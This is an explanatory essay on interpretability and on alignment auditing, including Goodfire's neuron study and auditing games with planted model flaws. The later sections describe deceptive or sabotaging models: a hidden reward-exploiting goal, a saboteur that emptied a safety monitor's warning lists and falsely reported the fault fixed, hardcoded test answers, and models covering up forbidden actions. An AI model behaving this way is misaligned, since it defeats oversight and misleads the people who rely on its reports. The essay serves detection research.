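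None of this guarantees that anyone will find a fault, even when the code is public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, announced in April 2026, describes a 16-year-old flaw that an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found in FFmpeg, a free program that many products use to handle video. Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem, because running a line many times does not test every value that might reach it.

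### Code that no person has read

Long before AI could write code, companies were shipping code they had not read. A Toyota manager testified that the company never received the source code of the Camry's second chip, the last safeguard against a runaway throttle. But a supplier's engineers had written that code, so somebody had understood it. Now that AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, it is less certain that anyone has understood it.

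Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). The team says that nobody has a complete picture of the program in their head. One proposed change went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, which is faster than people read. *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security* (Blake, 2026) reports that AI generated 75% of Google's new production code by April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. Approving a change can mean anything from studying every line to glancing at a summary.

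*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and managers in the US and Europe. Of those surveyed, 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written, though some of those organisations probably have people review it too. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 14% said their organisation had clear standards for reviewing AI-written code and applied them consistently. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in finding a shortage of human reviewers. These figures don't measure how much code people read before it ships, but they make it hard to believe that people read most of it closely.

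AI reviewers make up for some of this. Fortune's *Anthropic rolls out AI tool that can hunt software bugs* (2026) describes a tool, released by Anthropic in February 2026, that follows data through an entire program, checks its own findings and proposes repairs, which a developer must approve. *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the model Claude Opus 4.6 had by then found more than 500 previously unknown security flaws.

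It is harder to tell how much to trust an AI reviewer's approval. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* cites researchers who found that an AI that could detect nearly every real flaw also reported plausible but nonexistent ones in code that was already correct. AI reviewers can also miss real flaws. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how the blockchain company found faults in its own software that Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked. The company found them by trying to prove mathematically that the software was correct.

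### Machine-checked proofs

This method is called formal verification. Someone writes a specification, which states precisely what a program must do, and then a proof that the program always does it. A separate program checks each step of the proof. Until recently, this took experts years for any sizeable program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude did it for the compiled code of 123 public libraries (collections of code that other programs use).

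Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, started with existing tests that feed a library huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned each test into a general claim that no input below a certain size causes a crash, and Claude tried to prove it. The results cover 239 such tests and inputs of up to 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. While working on the proofs, Claude found hundreds of faults that the original tests had missed, including a security flaw in libexpat, a library that reads structured text files.

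The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). No one will read them, and no one needs to, because the program that checks them is reliable and small by comparison. People do have to read the specification. A proof applies only to the property someone chose to state and to a model of the computer that may leave things out. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) makes this point about AI-written proofs in general. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but the two car cases support their point.

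Volkswagen's software could easily have passed a proof that it would never crash, since it did exactly what its designers intended. For a proof to expose the cheating, someone would have had to specify that the pollution controls must work the same way on the road as on test rollers. A proof about Toyota's throttle code would probably have caught a stack overflow. But if the proof assumed that memory changes only when software writes to it, it would have missed the effect of a stray electrical fault on Task X.

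### Does it still matter whether a human has read the code?

In practice, whether a human has read it no longer distinguishes code from model weights very well. No human had read some of the software in a 2005 Camry, and the unread share is probably larger in software written this year.

Code still differs from a chatbot's weights, however, because people can read it when they have a reason to. Contag and colleagues found Volkswagen's test detector without the source code or help from the company, and could then look for it in hundreds of other versions of the software. Nobody can yet search a chatbot's weights for flattery the way CurveDiff searched engine software for test profiles. Proofs about networks are possible in principle, because their arithmetic is as precisely defined as any program's. It is much harder to see how anyone would specify "does not flatter people" in terms a proof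 checker could use.

AI-written code may still be harder to investigate than the Camry's was. NASA's engineers asked Toyota's staff most of their questions several times, until they were sure they understood the answers. If no person understands how a program works, investigators will have to question the AI that wrote it, and they will need to check its answers as carefully as Barr's team checked Toyota's.

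## Goodfire's neuron study: how much of a language model can be read

Barr's team could start from the names Toyota's programmers had given every variable in the Camry's throttle software, but the neurons in a language model have no names. To work out what a neuron does, researchers collect the inputs that make it respond most strongly and look for what those inputs have in common. For years they found no sensible pattern for most neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a start-up that develops interpretability tools, blamed this mostly on old network designs and weak tools. Cammarata now thinks that most neurons in modern language models do something people can describe.

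### Neurons that seemed to do several jobs

The best-known puzzle was a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image-recognition network, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning it appears to have several unrelated functions. If most neurons are like this, a list of what each one responds to is little help in predicting what the network will do.

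The leading explanation was superposition. According to this theory, a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons and lets the patterns overlap. Suppose a network has only two neurons and needs to represent three concepts. It could use these pairs of activations:

cat = (1, 0)
car = (−0.5, 0.87)
boat = (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that concept's pair of numbers and adds the results. If the picture shows only a cat, the check gives 1 for cat and −0.5 for car and boat, and the network can ignore negative results. Two neurons can therefore handle three concepts, as long as the concepts rarely appear together. But neither neuron has a clear meaning, since the first one goes up for cats and down for both cars and boats. Which concept gets which pair of numbers is also arbitrary, because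 the network would work just as well with any two concepts swapped.

Many researchers therefore gave up on single neurons and trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixed concepts. It takes a list of activations *x*, converts it into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, and uses those to rebuild the original as *x̂*. Training minimises

|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

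where no feature strength can be negative. The first part penalises errors in the copy. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The autoencoder learns to describe each input with a few features, which often correspond to recognisable ideas. This is how Anthropic found the 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet that Amodei described.

The drawback is that researchers end up studying a copy, and their account misses whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild. A Google DeepMind team that spent much of 2024 on the method saw no sign that this error would go away. The team's prediction that detectors built from these features would handle unfamiliar inputs better than ordinary detectors also mostly failed, as it reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Two autoencoders trained on the same network from different random starting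 points can also find different features. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list this among the method's failures in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field.

### A second look at the evidence

Cammarata helped create the view he now rejects. He worked on the early studies of InceptionV1, and he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape found in both cats and cars, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

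Cammarata has also changed his mind about the example that introduced superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found that a car detector in InceptionV1 seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons in a later layer. They thought the network was storing information about the car there for other neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now reports that nothing later in the network uses that combination of neurons. It was the only such circuit the two had published, and he knows of no others.

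Cammarata's retraining experiment is more persuasive than either reinterpretation. Researchers had found almost no readable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with design changes that engineers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Because the new network was no larger, a shortage of neurons cannot have made the original layer hard to read.

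He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger network had several for particular kinds. Superposition predicts instead that a smaller network will squeeze unrelated things together.

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining puzzles come from how neurons develop. In one language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this process recursive generalisation. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it an arbitrary mixture.

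However, an image classifier has a much narrower task than a chatbot, so the InceptionV1 result shows that a network can be readable but not that language models are.

### What the 90% counts

For language models, Cammarata's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They count poles rather than neurons. A neuron in a model of this kind calculates

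*a* = SiLU(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*)

where *x* is the list of numbers reaching the neuron, *g* and *u* are lists of learned weights, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pulls large negative ones close to zero. The neuron then adds a fixed pattern, multiplied by its activation *a*, to the model's running state. Since *u* · *x* can be positive or negative, so can *a*. A pole is one of these two signs. A neuron's positive and negative poles may respond to quite different things, and they push the model in opposite directions.

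Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. By contrast, a project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

These numbers overstate the change. The OpenAI project studied GPT-2, a much older model, and judged each description by how well another AI could use it to predict the neuron's activations. That is a harder test than whether a person can see one main job. Counting poles also raises the success rate, because a neuron with a different job at each pole counts as two successes. If 90% of poles were clear and the two poles of a neuron were independent, both would be clear in only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons.

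The result also depends on how many weak activations the researcher includes. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it could be counted as having one function or several. When Cammarata looked more closely at small samples and considered only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He included an overall figure because early reviewers felt lost without one, and he warns against treating it as precise.

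Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, found some support for his view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's state as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 adds "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's effect is simple, but that is hard to see from its inputs, and an existing automated description of it doesn't mention John.

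### Removing 92% of the activations

In November, Goodfire published a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), to accompany the essay. The paper studies a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which neurons are divided into groups called experts and a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few experts.

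Tigges and colleagues wanted to know how many neurons matter for any one token. In each layer, the experts that the router chooses for a token contain 4,096 neurons in total. The researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations in every layer and set the other 3,776 to zero. They then compared the model's loss in predicting the next token with that of the untouched model. Loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

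Removing 92.2% of these activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. If the normal loss were 2, it would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability the model gives the correct token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. Someone trying to explain a prediction could therefore ignore most of the chosen experts' neurons and still account for nearly all the model's accuracy.

The researchers next traced which earlier neurons activated each neuron and which later ones used its output. They grouped these connections into modes, or distinct functions. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. The researchers concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

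AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and the team tested the descriptions in three ways. Given a description, an AI judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage when the alternatives were random text. Agents could also use the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection. In the hardest test, the team removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could have repaired.

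The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. A judge told that a neuron detects Colorado only has to notice whether a passage is about Colorado. The 73% is better evidence, because a vague description would not let anyone predict the activations token by token.

Both figures also depend on the text the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous critic testingthewaters praises the work but asks for tests on gibberish, on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, and on prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. Developers most need an explanation in these situations. The critic proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would.

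Goodfire has a commercial interest in how much of a language model can be read. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This makes outside checks more valuable, and anyone with enough computing power can run them because Goodfire studied open-weight models.

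### Larger models use more neurons

On 28 November, the pseudonymous outside group inneratom-ai (2026) published *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. The group allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons it needed, instead of keeping a fixed number of neurons.

In models without experts, larger versions needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed more of them for each token.

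| Model family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The group also found that Goodfire's headline figure of 7.8% omits the one expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that is always active, and Goodfire did not remove any of that expert's neurons. When that expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

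This was the group's first post on the forum LessWrong, and it drew no comments, so it deserves less weight than a study that other researchers have examined. Its arithmetic is correct. The smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 layers of 2,048 neurons, and 37.9% of that total is about 14,000. The largest has 62 layers of 21,504, and 21.5% of that is about 286,600. Correct arithmetic doesn't confirm the measured shares, but the models are public and the experiment is easy to repeat. The finding is more moderate than the post's title, since a falling share is roughly what Goodfire would hope to see.

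The group measured how many neurons a model needs but had not measured how many neurons people can understand. It was still preparing a study of Cammarata's 90% figure. If the group's counts are right, even a model made entirely of readable neurons would become harder to follow as it grew.

### How 90% and 0.01% can both be right

Prominent researchers were unconvinced by Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems any easier, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Potts spoke before the technical paper appeared, and "hunch" is now too harsh. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought it did little to change the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that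 Nanda also thought Cammarata was using the word "readable" too loosely.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. He also wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

There is no agreed unit for measuring understanding, so Hilton's number is a judgement. It can be compatible with Cammarata's, because someone can name the parts of a system without being able to explain how they work together. Barr's team could read the name of every variable in the Camry's software but still needed about 18 months to work out what would happen if one task stopped.

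Even if most poles are clear, an answer that depends on many of them may be hard to explain fully. Suppose that 90% of poles are clear, that the unclear ones are scattered at random, and that explaining an answer requires every pole involved to be clear. An answer that depends on 10 poles then has a 0.9¹⁰ or 35% chance of being explainable. With 88 poles, the chance is below 0.01%. Requiring every pole to be clear is too strict, since an explanation with a gap may still be useful. But it may also not be enough, because someone could know what all 88 poles do and not see why together they produced that answer.

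For example, Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. The neurons generally represented related concepts, so someone could still read the fact, but only by considering those neurons together. Neurons are also only part of a language model. Attention heads move information from one token to another, and in Qwen3-32B they and the model's vocabulary account for about a quarter of the weights. Cammarata accepts that what he announced is not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

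### The labour of reading a model

Naming a model's neurons is now a manageable job. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, or 1,638,400. If a person spent ten minutes on each, the work would take about 273,000 hours, which 137 people working 2,000 hours each could finish in a year. At an assumed $50 an hour, their wages would come to about $14 million, which the largest AI companies could easily afford. Naming each neuron's two poles separately would double the hours and wages.

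Automated description removes most of this labour, leaving people to check samples. Checking 1,000 random descriptions would take 167 hours. If 900 were correct, the true share would probably be within two percentage points of 90%. But about 164,000 of the unchecked descriptions would still be wrong, and nobody would know which ones.

Understanding combinations of neurons is a much larger task. The neurons in Qwen3-32B form about 1.3 trillion pairs, and studying each pair for ten minutes would take one person 112 million working years. Most pairs are probably unrelated, so researchers usually start from one of the model's answers and trace only what contributed to it.

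Anthropic published a method for this called circuit tracing in March 2025. Its researchers trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made of more readable features similar to those in a sparse autoencoder. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features activated which others, removed the weak links, and checked the result by changing the corresponding patterns in the real model. The chain from Dallas through Texas to Austin came from this work. In another example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by two routes at once, one estimating the size of the answer and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, which shows that a chatbot can give a wrong explanation of how it reached a right answer.

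The researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A person needed a few hours to work through even a prompt of a few dozen words. At three hours each, 1,000 prompts would take 3,000 hours, and about 250 of them would yield satisfying insight. People send ChatGPT many millions of messages a day.

Goodfire's findings could reduce the work of tracing. If neurons are readable, researchers can trace them directly instead of training an imperfect substitute for each model. inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both small and faithful to the original model. AI agents could also do much of the tracing. Even then, a developer could not rule out a behaviour that no one had thought to trace, and users who rely on a chatbot never to do something would need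 that assurance.

### Models designed to be readable

Developers could instead change the training so that the finished model is easier to read. In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained small language models with nearly all of the weights held at zero, so each neuron was connected to only a few others. One task was to close a piece of text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers isolated the few connections that did this and showed that removing them made the model fail at the task. On average, the sets of connections needed for simple tasks, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text about as well.

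The method is inefficient because today's chips are designed for networks in which most weights are in use. OpenAI's sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. Training a leading chatbot this way would be infeasible, though companies might use small sparse models to study particular behaviours.

Guide Labs, a start-up, has tried another design on a larger model. Its Steerling-8B, released in February 2026, has eight billion weights and passes its predictions through a layer of concepts, many of which the company named in advance. Users can see which concepts contributed to a word and strengthen or weaken them. This makes the last stage much clearer than in an ordinary chatbot, but users still can't see why the network before that layer activated those concepts. A model can also learn to use a concept for more than its name suggests.

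Google DeepMind's team saw some progress on readable models in 2025 but no sign that the techniques would become efficient enough for the most capable models.

### Why two laboratories narrowed their aims

That judgement was one of several reasons the team stopped trying to explain networks completely. It had also been disappointed by its own and others' progress on that goal. The models had become harder to study too, because they now write long chains of reasoning, use other software and act over many steps, and most existing tools don't work well on such behaviour. The team decided to pick specific safety problems, try the simplest method first, and judge its work by measurable results.

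In its main example, Anthropic weakened an internal pattern linked to test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and measured misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Researchers derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Their understanding of the model was very incomplete, but it was enough to show that the original test result was misleading.

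One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that important discoveries often come from curiosity and that no one could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work. The objection has some force here, because Cammarata's retraining of a twelve-year-old image network had no obvious application. The team argued that the search for complete explanations should continue as one bet among several, and it could not rule out that the search would succeed with more time.

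Anthropic made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully by breaking it into readable components, but now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that recent models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more of what matters. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this.

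Some newer tools describe a set of activations in words without trying to name the model's parts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to write the description and another to rebuild the activations from it. An accurate reconstruction suggests that the description contains much of the same information, but the training does not directly reward the description for being true. Neurons also have practical uses. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than detectors trained on labelled examples, and that they can help auditors find hidden behaviours.

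According to Lindsey, the concern that models will reveal less in writing makes it more urgent to improve, test and use tools that monitor activations directly.

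## Audit experiments: can investigators find a flaw planted in a model

Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real chatbot, so researchers can't measure what share of them a given tool would find. Instead, they run "auditing games", in which they deliberately train a fault into a model and ask investigators who don't know what it is to look for it. Because the researchers know the answer, they can count how often each method succeeds.

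### The hidden-goal game

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit biases in the reward models that score a chatbot's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motivation produces dozens of odd habits. For example, it puts chocolate into every recipe and asks for tips.

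An investigator could notice both habits without seeing what connects them. But three of the four human teams that looked for the goal found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

That is a good result given that the model had learned to conceal its goal, but four teams are too few to show which tools made the difference. A team also can't play again once it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) adds that auditors vary in skill and that recruiting enough experts for reliable statistics is nearly impossible. Anthropic therefore gave the same game to AI agents, which can repeat it from scratch as often as researchers like.

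Anthropic's investigator agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the agent used the tools to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. The agent found the hidden goal in only 13% of single runs, partly because it tended to stick with its first idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to the agent's success. Anthropic had used this auditing game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

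### Finding saboteurs among innocent models

An auditor who knows that a model has a flaw only has to identify it, but before a real release the auditor must also decide whether one exists. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested this with five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's own work. The other two were harmless.

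Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor, produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to sort the five models, and sorted them all correctly. In one conversation, a saboteur model that was supposed to repair a crashing safety monitor emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported the problem fixed.

Petri's scores and summary report exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence no longer stood out when Petri combined thousands of conversations, because even the harmless models sometimes behaved badly. The researcher found the other two sabotaging models by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

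With only three saboteurs, an audit that catches half of such models would still catch all of them one time in eight. These saboteurs were also easy to catch, since nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing.

### AuditBench: 14 flaws in 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They chose 14 flaws, including flattering users, inventing citations, subtly favoring Russia's interests, and deferring to users who are wrong. They planted each flaw in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, training the model either on conversations that demonstrated the flaw or on invented documents that described it. They then used each of two methods to train the models not to reveal their flaws, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

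The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
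| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Completing a reply the auditor has begun, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the target model. They take it out of its usual role as an assistant answering a question, and a second AI model supplies many varied prompts. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The investigating agent often ignored them, or began the target's reply with words the target would probably have used anyway.

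Tools that read or changed a model's activations gave mixed results. On document-trained models with the weaker of the two kinds of secrecy training, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger kind, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Some tools misled the agent. A model pushed towards honesty often claimed to have faults it didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. In other runs, the agent had a good clue but didn't understand it. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder picked out features for competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

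The planted flaw most like ChatGPT's in April 2025 was deferring to users who are wrong. The agent found it in only 17 of 64 runs using ordinary chat, but in 41 of 64 with Petri's summaries. The summaries also distracted the agent from another flaw, excessive concern for animal welfare, which it found in 60 runs without them and 37 with them.

The test behind these percentages was lenient in one respect, because every model had a planted flaw and the agent needed only one correct guess out of ten. A company with ten guesses about its own chatbot would still have to find out which, if any, were true.

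### How much access does an auditor need?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and examine outputs. White-box access adds the weights and activations, and lets the auditor train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer made and uses the system, such as documents, source code, training data and internal test results. The Bosch manuals that helped researchers understand Volkswagen's engine software would count as outside-the-box access.

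They argue against relying on queries because a system accepts far too many possible inputs to try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Auditors also can't tell from queries whether a good answer came from the model or from a filter around it. A query can prove that a failure exists, but no finite number of queries can guarantee that there are none without further assumptions.

Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might adjust its answers to a user's politics. An auditor with black-box access can only collect answers and look for signs of pandering. With white-box access, the auditor could train a classifier to tell from the model's activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier failed, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not pander to users' politics.

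Querying a small model can be enough to find a planted flaw. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, using 25 facts about each patient. They made 24 flawed copies and asked GPT-6 Astra to audit all 32 models three times, using only their predictions. One kind of flaw lowered the predicted risk for a particular group, for example from 50% to 27%. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). A conventional program found all 24, but Liu and Yang had designed it for the kinds of flaw they had planted. When they also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two of the models, its descriptions of what those models computed were hardly any more accurate.

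GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 reports, about 11 per run, and 60% of them failed. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to count, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something that was not in the model.

A chatbot accepts any text, so an auditor cannot vary its inputs one at a time, as GPT-6 Astra could with 25 facts about a patient. AuditBench's three best tools still used only queries, but they need more control than customers usually have. Someone typing into ChatGPT's website can't write the first words of its reply or remove the formatting that marks who is speaking. An auditor with white-box access can also ask questions, so these results don't show that queries alone are the best way to audit a chatbot. The agents did worse with some white-box tools because they had limited time and used it badly, which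 is a reason to improve the tools and the agents rather than withhold access.

The evidence for white-box access is stronger when auditors use it to train the model further. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of models, then trained a single adapter (a small set of additional weights) that made each of those models describe its own behaviour. When they attached the adapter to the AuditBench models, which were not used to train it, the investigator agent succeeded in 59% of runs. In their comparison, the best earlier white-box tool reached 44% and the best black-box tool 53%. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their own best tool, so the adapter may be only slightly better.

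Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a copy of the hidden-goal model. Across 100 questions, the model's answers revealed 16 of its 52 planted habits, compared with two without the adapter. None of the answers revealed the goal behind the habits.

Another method relies on how quickly a model learns. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained models on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a small, random share of the weights change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up faster under this limit. They tested the idea on five pairs of matching models. One model in each pair misbehaved only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers, and the other did not have this flaw. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish the flawed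 models from the others. After training with 5% of the weights free to change, the flawed model showed more of the behaviour in all five pairs. However, the auditor has to suspect a particular behaviour to write the examples.

It is less clear how much auditors gain by reading activations. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method for describing activations in words, which developers already use in pre-release audits. They gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, tasks such as identifying an essay writer's native language. The model was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text, so the activations held information that it did not report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, which is far more capable, did much better from the text alone. The descriptions also contain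 many false claims. Bazzani and Mossing cite another study in which such tools were no better than reading the conversation at predicting whether changing the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

Outside-the-box access clearly helped in the hidden-goal game, where Anthropic's agents won partly by searching the training data. Information about how people use a model can also make tests more realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an AI auditor system prompts, software tools and code from real use. The auditor's score on their measure of how well its test conversations passed for real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which it caught models cheating on coding tasks did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring about the earlier, less realistic tests, though most of the new ones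 still did not pass for real use.

Casper and colleagues are therefore right about chatbots, though their argument does not apply to every small prediction model. But access to the weights is not enough on its own. An auditor who has the weights but no good way to use them may do worse than one who asks the model well-chosen questions.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

The way researchers plant a flaw strongly affects how easy it is to find. Across all the AuditBench tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 flaws. The easiest group had been trained on documents describing the flaw. When an auditor asks such a model to continue raw text, it may reproduce part of those documents, and agents using the best tool for this group succeeded in 86.6% of runs. Nobody wrote documents describing GPT-4o's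 tendency to flatter people, so this technique would have had less text to recover in April 2025.

Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internal representations, which may also make planted flaws easier to find. A flaw that develops during ordinary training may be spread more widely.

However, some planted flaws are harder to find than natural ones because researchers train the models to hide them. GPT-4o was not trained to hide its flattery, and users noticed it within days.

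A badly made test model can also mislead researchers about how well their tools work. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined models that other researchers had trained to follow a secret rule when deciding whether to buy a car. The training had rewarded answering only yes or no, and one of the models could no longer give any reason for its decision. Testing on such a model would make questioning seem less useful than it is.

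Wang and colleagues then planted biases about patients' race, sex or age in medical models and had an AI agent audit 163 of them. Racial bias was the easiest to find and age bias the hardest. All three white-box tools helped the agent find racial bias, but one made it worse at finding age bias. Questioning worked best on models that mentioned the bias when they explained their answers. A single success rate for audits would not show these differences.

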